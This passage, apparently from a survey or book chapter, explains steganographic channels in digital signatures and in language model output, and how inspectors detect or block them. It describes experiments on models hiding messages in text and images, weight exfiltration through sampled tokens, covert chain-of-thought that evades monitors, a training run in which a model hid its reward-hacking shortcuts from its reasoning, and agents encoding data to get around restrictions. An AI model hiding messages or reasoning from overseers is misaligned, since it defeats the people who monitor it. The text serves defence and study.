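Many digital signatures have far more room for hidden bits than the two-key example, because the signer has to choose a random number each time. Simmons demonstrated this with a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal. Everyone knows a prime number p and another number w. The signer has a secret number u and publishes k = wᵘ (mod p), meaning the remainder after dividing by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates

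x = wʳ (mod p),

and then finds the y for which

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that wᵐ and kˣxʸ leave the same remainder when divided by p.

The signer hides a number by using it as r. For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, a signer who wants to sign the message 13 and hide the number 3 calculates x = 5³ = 10 (mod 23). The second equation becomes 13 = 70 + 3y (mod 22), which gives y = 3. An inspector who checks the signature gets 21 on both sides, so it is valid. A reader who knows u can calculate 13 − 70 = 9 (mod 22) and divide by y to recover the hidden 3.

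Real signatures use much larger numbers. Simmons reported in 1998 that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in one signature. In the ElGamal scheme, the hidden message can be as long as the open one without making forgery any easier for outsiders. But anyone reading the hidden message has to know the signer's secret number and could use it to sign messages in the signer's name.

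*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a way to avoid sharing that secret in DSA, a widely used scheme related to ElGamal's. The method is again rejection sampling. The signer tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the hidden message, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average. A government could use such a channel to mark a digital passport with its holder's HIV status or criminal record, and the holder would see only a valid signature.

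The chapter's remedy is a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA. A basic RSA signature on a message m is the only number s below n for which sᵉ = m (mod n), where n and e are public. An inspector who checks the equation therefore knows that the signer could not have sent any other valid signature. Some versions of RSA add random data to the message before signing it, which reopens the channel.

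The inspector needs to be able to check that the sender had only one option. A DSA signer could promise to calculate the random number from the message by a fixed secret rule, but an inspector who does not know the rule cannot tell whether the signer followed it.

If a scheme needs a random number, the signer and the inspector can choose it together. With the same small numbers as before, one way to do this is:

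1. The signer picks 3 and shows the inspector 5³ = 10 (mod 23), which commits the signer to 3. With numbers of realistic size, the inspector could not work out the signer's choice from this.
2. The inspector picks a random number, such as 5, from those that have no factor in common with 22.
3. The signer has to use r = 3 × 5 = 15, which makes x = 5¹⁵ = 19 (mod 23).
4. The inspector confirms that 10⁵ is also 19 (mod 23), checks the signature and passes it on.

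The signer committed to 3 before seeing the inspector's number, so r is random regardless of what the signer wanted to hide. The signer can still refuse to finish when r doesn't contain the bits they want. If the inspector allows a restart each time, the signer can keep trying until it does, so the inspector should treat a refusal as a warning sign.

Before signing anything, a sender may also have made choices that help hide information, by picking the key or building the device. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how designers dealt with this for earthquake sensors that monitor a nuclear test ban. Each sensor generated its own keys after both countries had sealed it. Under some proposals, one country would build several devices and the other would take a random sample of them apart. If one of ten devices contains a hidden transmitter and the inspectors dismantle nine, they have a 90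 percent chance of finding it.

### Re-running a language model

A language model also uses random numbers, and an inspector can stop the sender from choosing them. The program that picks the tokens usually generates all these numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, it should pick the same tokens again.

In the earlier weather forecast, "mild" has a probability of 1/2 and "cold" 1/4. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the words in proportion to their probabilities, and "cold" covers 0.5 to 0.75. If the seed produces 0.61, the next word has to be "cold". An inspector who repeats the calculation and finds "wet" in the text knows that something other than the seed determined the choice.

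Rinberg and colleagues used this idea to build a defence against a hacked server that hides a company's model in its answers to users. The system records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted computer then re-runs a random sample and compares the tokens. It can check a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating it.

The inspector has to sample answers unpredictably, or the sender will hide payloads only in answers that won't be checked. If the inspector checks 1 percent of answers, a sender who hides detectable payloads in 100 of them has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection. If 500 answers carry payloads, the chance falls to 0.7 percent.

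Even honest re-runs do not match perfectly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order may depend on how many other users the server is handling. If the random number falls very close to the boundary between "mild" and "cold", a tiny difference can change which word is chosen.

An inspector who ignored all such mismatches would let the sender choose tokens freely, and each freely chosen token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry about 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely rounding alone is to produce each token, and flag the ones that are too unlikely. A sender who wants to avoid detection can use only the answers that would pass. If 1,024 answers would pass for a given prompt and seed, the choice among them can carry at most ten bits.

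For a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the information a sender could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed amount of daily traffic, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A 500-token page could hide about 50 bits, down from 1,500. But a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the data centre runs at full capacity and the attacker controls all of its output.

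Exact reproduction would remove even this leak, because a single mismatched token would be enough to raise the alarm. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, many systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results regardless of that number, apparently with little loss of speed.

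Other ways of checking a model's output are slower or prove less. A cryptographic proof can show that a computer did a calculation correctly without anyone repeating it, but Rinberg and colleagues report that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Comparing records of the model's internal calculations can confirm that the model processed a text, but a dishonest server could write any text it liked, run the model on it and produce matching records.

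Re-running the model checks only the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the sender cannot use timing or other side channels, that nobody has tampered with the records, and that the checking computer can be trusted. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that the seed can also carry information, so the inspector should not let the sender pick it.

A perfect match shows that the answer follows from the model, the prompt and the seed, but any of the three could contain the sender's choices. Suppose someone trained a model to write "big" when a customer's file mentions a debt and "large" when it does not. The trusted computer runs the same model on the same file, so it reproduces the signal. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

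The prompt can also be used to put a hidden message in the answer. It may contain an instruction to use a code, which the model will follow again in the re-run. Or the person writing it may try 1,000 harmless variations and keep the one whose answer contains the right ten bits. To find a signal about the customer's debt, the inspector can compare two runs that differ only in the debt, as with the hospital letters. To limit what the prompt's author can do, someone else has to choose the wording.

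## Inspecting text and images made by AI models

An AI model can also hide a message unaided in an answer as it writes. This is much harder than range coding, where a separate program chooses the words from known probabilities. The sender has to devise a scheme, follow it without mistakes and still produce an answer that looks ordinary. The reader has to decode the result and, if the two have had no contact, must first work out the scheme.

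Even a low error rate per bit makes a mistake likely somewhere in a short message. The phrase "serene lakes" takes 96 bits in the usual computer encoding for text, 8 for each character. A model that gets each bit right 99 percent of the time will get all 96 right only 38 percent of the time.

### Separating the sender from the reader

Many experiments report only whether a message came through. If it did not, the sender may have failed to put it in the text, or the reader may have failed to get it out. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, examined the two roles separately. They used three of the smaller commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. Each test had three steps:

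1. The sender received an everyday request, a phrase of one to four words to hide in the answer, and one of six encoding rules.
2. Another copy of the same model received the request, the answer and the rule, and tried to recover the phrase.
3. A program that knew the phrase searched the answer for it, in every form the program could recognise.

The researchers collected 400 answers for each combination of model and rule, or 7,200 in all. They supplied the rules, so the experiment did not test whether a model can devise a complete scheme.

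| Model | Phrases a copy of the model recovered | Phrases the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53% | 50% |

The models recovered some phrases that the program could not find, so the program's figures are probably too low. Even so, the program found the phrase in only 168 of the 2,379 answers where the readers failed, so the sender had probably not encoded the phrase correctly in most of the others.

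Two of the rules asked for an acrostic, in which the first letters of sentences spell the phrase. With the simpler rule, GPT-5.4 mini got 78 percent of the letters right on average and spelled the whole phrase in 210 of 400 answers. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have spelled only about 9 percent of ten-letter phrases correctly, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the answers. The harder rule needed almost twice as many sentences. GPT-5.4 mini followed it fully in only 17 answers, mainly because 337 were too short to hold the phrase, while Gemini followed it fully in 338 answers.

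An answer can follow a rule and still look unnatural. Some answers contained a visible string of code, which any inspector would question. Others hid the phrase better but read strangely. A Gemini answer that concealed "serene lakes" began "That old union was soon made the first league set out then" and used 96 words to carry 96 bits. Range coding could hide the same number of bits in about 16 tokens of fluent text from GPT-2.

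### Getting the message out

Some of the rules left part of the scheme open. For example, one required the sender to turn the phrase into 0s and 1s but didn't specify how to represent these in an ordinary sentence. In 706 answers, 675 of them written by Gemini, the program found the phrase in patterns of word lengths or first letters that the instructions had not mentioned. To check for coincidences, Tailor and colleagues searched 1,500 answers for phrases that nobody had hidden there, and found none.

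All three models then received the same 158 answers, each with a phrase hidden in one of these unmentioned patterns. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. All three had been told the encoding rule and that there was a phrase to find. An inspector who relied on Claude Haiku would therefore have missed almost every message, even with far more information than an inspector usually has.

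Gemini had written 153 of the 158 answers. It may be better at reading text in general, or it may be especially good at recognising patterns in its own writing. This comparison does not show which.

To find out why the other models failed, the researchers gave them increasing amounts of help with 72 of Gemini's answers:

| Help | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding rule only | 5 | 16 |
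| Instructions for extracting the code from the text | 57 | 30 |
| The correctly extracted code | 56 | 72 |

(The scoring in the last row was stricter, which may be why Claude's result is no higher there than in the row above.)

GPT-5.4 mini turned the code into the phrase every time it was given the right code. When it had to extract the code itself using step-by-step instructions, it got the code exactly right in only 29 of 72 cases. Tailor and colleagues conclude that extraction is a major bottleneck. Claude's main difficulty seems to have been knowing what to look for, because instructions alone raised its score from 5 to 57.

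Neither weakness should reassure an inspector much. The extraction these models failed at consists of counting and sorting letters. A short computer program can do this without error, so a reader that can run code can avoid the difficulty.

The largest models may be able to recognise an image from its raw colour values without running a program. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) wrote out the 45,000 colour values of a small picture of a playing card as a plain list of numbers, without the picture's width or height. They asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what the file was and told it to use tools only to read the file. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct, and it gave the same answer when they changed the picture's width. The picture came from Wikipedia, so Astra may have seen it in training, and a single card is weak evidence. Still, the result is a reason not to assume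 that limits measured on small models also apply to large ones.

### A reader that corrects mistakes

Tailor and colleagues also edited the hidden phrases in the answers, then had Gemini read the answers again. When they replaced a phrase completely, Gemini gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed a single character, it gave the new phrase in only 4 of 58 cases and the old one in 44. For example, it still gave "media molds us" after they changed the phrase to "meeia molds us". It did give the new phrase when they changed "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", where both versions make sense.

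The likely explanation is that English is redundant, so a language model can restore a damaged phrase. An inspector who lightly alters a text and garbles one letter of the payload may therefore leave it readable. The same alteration would do more damage to a random encryption key, because the reader could not use spelling to correct the error.

### Messages in pictures

In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (October 2026), Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1, a much more capable Anthropic model, 50 short messages and asked it to hide each one in a picture. They supplied no encoding rule, so Fable had to choose the scheme itself. Fable draws by writing SVG, a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes, so it could choose the position, size and colour of everything in the scene.

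The researchers then showed another copy of Fable, in a new session, a screenshot of each picture but not the SVG code, and asked whether the picture contained a message and, if so, what it was. *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. The difference could easily be due to chance. Dellinger does not say whether a message with one wrong letter counted as a success.

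One picture shows a lake at night, with mountains, a moon and 40 stars. The stars encode "THE MONSTER ACTS ON THE MOONSHINE MODULE", with one star for each letter or space. If each star can stand for any of 27 characters, the 40 stars can carry 190 bits, more than enough for a 128-bit key.

Tests that look for disturbed pixel values are of little use here, because Fable drew a new picture rather than altering an existing photograph, and any arrangement of stars is a plausible night sky. An inspector would do much better to alter the picture. Redrawing the stars at random heights removes this message, and few viewers would object.

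The experiment shows much less about whether an inspector would notice such a message. Every picture contained one, and Dellinger reports that the researchers told the readers to look for it and let them use Python. Dellinger mentions no test with human inspectors. The article's only evidence on noticing comes from a user of the social network X, who needed quite leading prompts before Fable or Astra identified the message in the night scene. A model asked only to describe or check a picture may therefore miss a message that it could read if asked to look for one.

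An inspector who does ask directly has to watch for false alarms. The formula for unicity distance implies that a model that tries a million schemes can be expected to find a sensible message of about six letters by chance in a picture with no hidden message. The sentence in the stars has 34 letters, far too many to be an accident. If a model reports finding "ROOF" in a skyline, the inspector should want more evidence, because a four-letter word could easily appear by chance.

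### Change since 2025

In the best results from 2025, models told to hide a message passed payloads of up to 24 bits undetected, with an accuracy of up to 65 percent. Twenty-four bits is slightly more than the 20 that spell "ROOF". Artur Zolkowski and colleagues, whose prompts and phrases Tailor and colleagues reused, called leading models' abilities that year "early signs". By October 2026, Fable was hiding whole sentences without being told how, and other sessions were reading most of them.

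These results do not form a single trend, because the 2025 figure counts a message only if it escaped detection, while the picture experiment counted only whether a reader recovered it. Hiding a message may also be easier in pictures than in text, because an extra star does not have to fit the grammar of a sentence.

In all of these experiments, someone told the model to hide a message, so they measure ability, not how often a model would hide one unasked. Dellinger notes a case outside such tests, in which OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions during the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

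### Agreement without contact

The two copies of Fable had no key and had not agreed on a scheme. One explanation for their success is that similar training leads models to use the same conventions. Kezin and colleagues sorted Fable's schemes into five kinds. In 33 of the 50 pictures, the heights of objects stood for letters, and 23 of those pictures showed a city skyline at night. A reader who tried heights first would have started with the right kind of scheme about two-thirds of the time.

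The choice among five kinds, when one is this common, has an entropy of at most 1.6 bits. The reader still had to work out details such as which height stood for which letter, but this is a very weak substitute for a 128-bit key.

The other explanation is that the readers simply solved a puzzle. Astra's results support this, because it read Fable's pictures at least as well as Fable did, even though it preferred different techniques, including Morse code and acrostics, when the researchers gave it the same task. Gemini's unmentioned patterns are evidence against this explanation, since the other models could hardly read them, but those were weaker models working on text.

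Under either explanation, if a model can recover a message using only the picture and its own training, an inspector with a similar model can try to do the same. Tests in 2025 gave this approach some support, since models from other companies decoded one model's messages as well as a copy of that model did.

This advantage depends on the inspector's model being about as capable as the reader. It also disappears if the sender encrypts the message before hiding it, with either a shared key or the reader's public key.

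### Looking inside the model

An inspector who cannot decode a model's output may still find evidence of hidden content in the calculations that produced it. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) studied models fine-tuned (trained further) to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in their answers. They argue that comparing such a model's output with the original model's proves little, because innocent fine-tuning also changes a model's choice of words.

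They looked at the models' internal activity instead, the numbers that a model calculates in successive layers before it chooses each token. They tested two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama and Ministral:

1. They gave a fine-tuned model 1,000 prompts, each containing a different four-letter secret, and recorded its activity in four layers as it answered.
2. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the secret's 32 bits from this activity.
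3. They repeated the procedure with the base model, the version from before the fine-tuning, and compared the results.

Both versions were given the secret in the prompt, so the evidence is the difference between them. The probes were up to 33 percent more accurate on the fine-tuned models. In the final layer, they predicted 95 to 100 percent of the bits for most of these models. Their accuracy on the base models levelled off at roughly 60 percent. The prompts were in a different style from those used in the fine-tuning, so familiar examples alone do not explain the probes' accuracy.

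These probes require knowledge of how the model encodes the secret. Westphal and colleagues also trained probes to recover the secret without that knowledge, and those probes also did better on the fine-tuned models, though the difference was smaller.

A model trained only to hide secrets might be unusually easy to catch, so the researchers fine-tuned more models on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples were ordinary instructions and answers. The probes still predicted at least 96 percent of the bits in 15 of 16 cases.

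In another test, they scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The probes for individual bits could then tell the fine-tuned model from the base model in only three of eight cases. The probes for the whole secret still worked, except on the version of Ministral that was fine-tuned with all its weights trainable. A model's internal activity can therefore reveal that it is encoding something even when nobody can recover it from the text.

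The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company's customers usually do not have. The inspector also needs the base model for comparison and must guess what kind of secret to plant in the prompts. A probe trained on four-letter strings might not detect a customer's debts hidden in a model's output.

A strong signal in the last layer would also be expected if the model were openly repeating the secret, as when a user asks it to quote an account number. The inspector should therefore use tasks whose answers have no reason to include the secret. If an outside program chooses the words, as in range coding, the model is never given the payload to encode, so this signal may be absent. Westphal and colleagues add that future training methods may produce models that hide secrets without the probes detecting it.

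## Inspecting the written reasoning of AI models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and an inspector can read this text for signs that the model planned something harmful. How much the text proves depends largely on whether the model needed to write it to reach its answer.

A model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out at once. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) calls the result of one pass a snap answer. For a harder problem, the model writes down intermediate results that later passes can use. Asked for 234 × 789, it might write that 234 × 800 is 187,200 and 234 × 11 is 2,574, then subtract to get 184,626, and a reader can follow the same steps.

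Suppose a model prepares a company's accounts, and an inspector wants to know whether it also planned a fraud. If the fraud takes too many steps to plan internally, the model has to write some of them down. A transcript with no trace of a plan is then evidence that there was no plan. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that essentially the only gap in this argument is that the model might have planned the fraud in text that seems to be about something else.

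### Unfaithful, encoded and steganographic reasoning

Written reasoning can mislead an inspector in three ways:

| Kind of reasoning | Where the real steps are | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Inside the model | A plausible account that does not match the real reasons |
| Encoded, without a disguise | In the text | Text that makes no sense |
| Steganographic | In the text | Sensible reasoning about another subject |

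If a model rejects a job applicant because of their name but writes that they lack experience, its account is unfaithful. An unfaithful account can fool a reader completely, but only about decisions the model can make internally, without writing out its reasoning. It does not help the model work out a long plan, because it contains none of the reasoning the plan requires.

A model can use encoded reasoning to work through a long task. If the code is undisguised, an inspector can't read the plan but can see that something is unreadable and refuse to certify the transcript. Steganographic reasoning also lets the model do the work, but it leaves nothing odd to notice, so it is the only one of the three that would get past a careful reader on a long task.

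Researchers define steganographic reasoning in different ways. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning as steganographic if a particular monitor fails to detect it and the model uses the specific tokens to solve its task. If the monitor only searches for forbidden words, a crude code meets this definition even if a person would spot it at once. Schulz and colleagues require the text to appear to be about another subject.

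### Why nobody has seen it in a production model

Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They give three possible explanations: training may put little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over what they write in it, or the skill may be hard to learn.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports that leading reasoning models have little ability to control their written reasoning. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

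Earlier experiments also suggested that steganographic reasoning is hard. *NEST* (2026) found that leading models could manage only its simplest forms, in toy counting tasks, although they were improving. *NEST* tested 34 models, but only by prompting them. A model that fails when prompted might still learn the skill in training, so Schulz and colleagues also tried training.

### How the September 2026 comparison worked

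Schulz and colleagues compared three behaviours:

- **Passing a message:** the model hides values that it already has in an ordinary-looking answer.
- **Illegible reasoning:** the model calculates step by step in a code, without trying to disguise it.
- **Steganographic reasoning:** the model calculates step by step in a code while writing an ordinary-looking answer to an unrelated request.

The researchers switched off the models' usual written reasoning and had them do all of this in their answers instead. This removed the problem of the models' limited control over their reasoning, so a failure would show that the skill itself was hard.

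The hidden calculations were simple. In one, the model kept a running total and recorded only the remainder after dividing by a small number. In its easiest version, each instruction was to keep or flip a value of 0 or 1. The other was a shell game, in which a series of moves rearranged five cups, one of which hid a ball.

The shell game was included because a model may not need to write down a running total, since it can combine many of the inputs at once inside its layers. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers can track the cups this way for only a limited number of moves, so in a long enough game it has to write down where the ball is. The theory does not establish whether ten moves are enough to require this.

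A program decoded each answer and calculated the share of intermediate values that were correct, which Schulz and colleagues call the encoding accuracy. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted answers scoring 3 or less as covert.

A model might calculate the values internally and then write them down, so high encoding accuracy does not show that the hidden text helped it solve the problem. The researchers therefore had each model solve the same problems with no written steps. Only a better result than this control could show that the written steps helped. They also measured how well the models did with ordinary, readable reasoning.

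### Results from prompting

In the first experiments, eight leading models received a description of a code and two worked examples, then had to hide ten values in the opening of an answer to an everyday request. Several combinations of model and code were both accurate and covert when the task was to pass a message, but essentially none were when the models had to calculate the values themselves.

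The pattern of mistakes suggests why. The models got almost every value right when they passed a message, but when they had to calculate, they got the first few right and did no better than guessing on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, which amounts to passing a message.

The control supports this. In the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than without written steps. GPT-5.5 did better with illegible reasoning after a few examples, but its steganographic reasoning did not improve however many examples it received.

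*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) reported a small benefit from hidden reasoning in a similar task. Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and concluded that the benefit probably did not come from steganographic reasoning.

They then chose a more convenient disguise, a puzzle about packing items of different weights. A model solving it tries several packings and picks the best. Which ones it tries is mostly arbitrary, so the answer contains many choices nobody would question. The hidden task was to keep or flip a value 24 times.

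GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed. It recorded all 24 values correctly and got the final answer right 92 percent of the time. When it wrote no steps, and so had no hidden record, it was right 46 percent of the time, no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Results from training

Schulz and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had to hide five values, each 0 or 1, in its answers to short reasoning questions. The reward depended on how accurately the model encoded the values, and it fell if the monitor flagged the answer as suspicious.

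The model learned illegible reasoning almost immediately and learned to pass messages within about a hundred training steps, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on both. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning stalled at 69 percent and was still there when the run ended after 760 steps. It got the first value right, but was close to guessing from the third onwards. A model that worked out two values internally and guessed the other three would score 70 percent on average, so the result is little evidence that the model was using what it had written.

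The penalty for suspicious text does not explain the difference, because the same penalty applied to messages. The choice of code does not explain it either, because when the model could design its own, it again learned the two easier behaviours quickly, while steganographic reasoning stayed just above chance.

The result was again very different for the packing puzzle, where encoding accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent within about 20 steps, with nine values to record.

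That run rewarded every correct value, which ordinary training would not do, so Schulz and colleagues repeated it with a reward only for the right final answer. The same model stayed at chance. A much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, got every final answer right by step 30. Its record of the intermediate values also became perfect, although it was not rewarded for keeping one. The prompt had described a code, and the model started using it because it helped the model get the right answer.

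With reinforcement learning, a model can only improve on a behaviour it has already stumbled on. To find out whether this was the obstacle, the researchers also used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate finished examples. A program wrote the hidden values into ordinary answers, so every example was correct. This table shows how many training steps the models needed to reach 95 percent encoding accuracy:

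| Model | Running total: message | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: message | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
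| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Illegible reasoning took at most 200 steps in each of these cases. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of eleven cases and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as passing a message.

The failures follow no clear pattern. The model gpt-oss-120B learned to hide the shell game but not the running total, which should be easier. Two of the five failures are weak evidence because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice as many steps as messages had needed, while the other three ran for about ten times as many.

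### Checking that the model uses its hidden steps

The researchers also changed one value in the hidden records to test whether the successful models relied on them. Suppose the inputs are 2, 5, 4 and 3, and the model records the remainder after dividing each running total by 3. The correct record is 2, 1, 2, 2. If someone changes the second value to 0, a model that reads its own record will continue with 1 and 1. A model that calculates everything internally will still continue with 2 and 2.

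After the first three or four values, no successful model returned to the correct record. Some carried the error forward, as a model that reads its record would. Others lost track and produced values that matched neither the correct record nor the altered one.

Schulz and colleagues consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models used the hidden text to reason. A record with a mistake in it is unlike anything the models saw in training, so the test shows only which source the models follow when the record and their internal calculation disagree.

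### Why calculating in disguise is harder

Models learned each half of the skill easily and struggled to combine them. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in how much the model has to do in a single pass:

| Behaviour | Read the last value | Calculate the next | Put it into code | Continue the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illegible reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
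| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A person would have a similar problem. Copying a list of numbers into a letter using an agreed code is fairly easy, and so is doing sums in code on scrap paper. Doing the sums inside the letter, with no scrap paper and while keeping the letter coherent, is much harder.

The packing puzzle fits this explanation. Almost any packing will do at the points where the model records a value, so the ordinary answer does not restrict the model's choice there, and the task becomes much like illegible reasoning. The experiments were not designed to test the explanation, and Schulz and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis.

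If they are right, an inspector should worry more about text with many arbitrary choices than about a tightly argued paragraph. Transcripts of AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, contain many such choices. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in code as an example.

Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what current models can learn, because the models had explicit instructions or training and the calculations were far simpler than a harmful plan. There are two reasons to doubt that limit. Someone may find a code that is as easy to use as the one in the packing puzzle but works in any text. The researchers also could prompt the leading models but not train them, so they trained smaller ones. In both the prompting and the reinforcement learning experiments, the model that succeeded was one of the more capable ones. The researchers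 would like the leading companies to repeat the training on their own models.

### What happens when training penalises words

Developers may try to shape a model's written reasoning because they want it to look presentable to customers, or because they hope that a model which stops writing about bad behaviour will also stop behaving badly.

Skaf and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. They rewarded it for correct answers and penalised it for using certain words it normally needed in its reasoning. They did not suggest that it use a code.

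Researchers penalised a model for using the usual multiplication symbol in a multiplication task, and it switched to a substitute. They extended the list of forbidden terms twice, the second time to about 70, and each time the model found a substitute not on the list. In another task, which required tracking which side of a coin was up, the model replaced the words for the two sides with single letters that had no obvious connection to them.

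The model still depended on these letters. It was right 98 percent of the time when it wrote its own reasoning. When the researchers filled in the first letter, using the same one regardless of the correct side, accuracy fell to about 55 percent, close to guessing. Filling in only the label that normally came before the letter did not change accuracy.

In a third task, Skaf and colleagues penalised a set of names, and the model learned to replace names in general, including some that had not appeared in that training. They worry that a model could learn to use codes under a harmless-looking penalty, perhaps one meant to make its reasoning more pleasant to read, and later use the same skill to hide something dangerous.

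Even this simple code was hard for the model to discover. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a companion post about the coin and multiplication tasks, reports that only one of three runs with the final settings learned to avoid the penalty and still get the answers right. When the researchers suggested a pair of substitute words, the model learned quickly and consistently, so finding a code seems to have been the main obstacle. The post also cautions that large companies' training runs use many more attempts, which makes a lucky discovery more likely.

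None of this was steganographic by Schulz and colleagues' definition. The monitor was a program that searched for words on a list, but a person reading the coin transcripts would see a column of unexplained letters and could probably guess what they meant.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Pressure on a model's written reasoning can also make the model leave things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

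Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives these results for the run, which was small and not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

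If the features in the first row are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty had made the model mention fewer shortcuts. Even at the end of the penalised run, though, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

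The substitutes that Skaf and colleagues found were a code, because the model needed them to get its answers right. In Google's results, the model seems to have stopped mentioning its shortcuts, which it could do because many shortcuts don't require a long calculation. These results do not rule out a code, however.

Coded reasoning and omitted reasoning call for different checks. If the reasoning contains a code, the inspector can alter the suspicious parts, or have the model continue from a paraphrase, and see whether the model's accuracy drops. If the model has left something out, the text contains nothing to decode, so the inspector has to look at what the model did, for instance by checking whether its program works on cases that were not in the tests.

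More training may repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with models whose reasoning had become less useful to inspectors, in one case because of training against a monitor. Without using a monitor, they rewarded the models for reasoning that had more mutual information with their answers. Inspection became more effective in all three cases. Coded reasoning can also carry a lot of information about an answer, so an inspector would still need to check that people can read the reasoning.

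### Detecting the skill through transfer

A model may be able to reason steganographically even if it has not done so in any transcript the inspector has seen. In a December 2026 proposal, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and three colleagues suggest looking for this ability through transfer, the effect of learning one task on learning another.

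A model that can already disguise its calculations might learn a new way to do so unusually fast, and an inspector could look for this. In supervised training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 steps to learn to pass messages and 10,200 to learn steganographic reasoning with the running total. If a later version needed 500 steps for the first task and only 600 for the second, the inspector would have reason to suspect that it had already learned most of the second skill elsewhere.

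The comparison with messages matters because some models learn everything faster. Inkling-Small learned to hide the shell game in only 900 steps, but it had learned to pass messages in 300. The inspector also needs permission to train a copy of the model. Because the test teaches the copy the skill, the inspector would have to destroy it afterwards or keep it away from users. A positive result would show that the model has the ability but would leave open whether it has used it.

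### What a clean transcript supports

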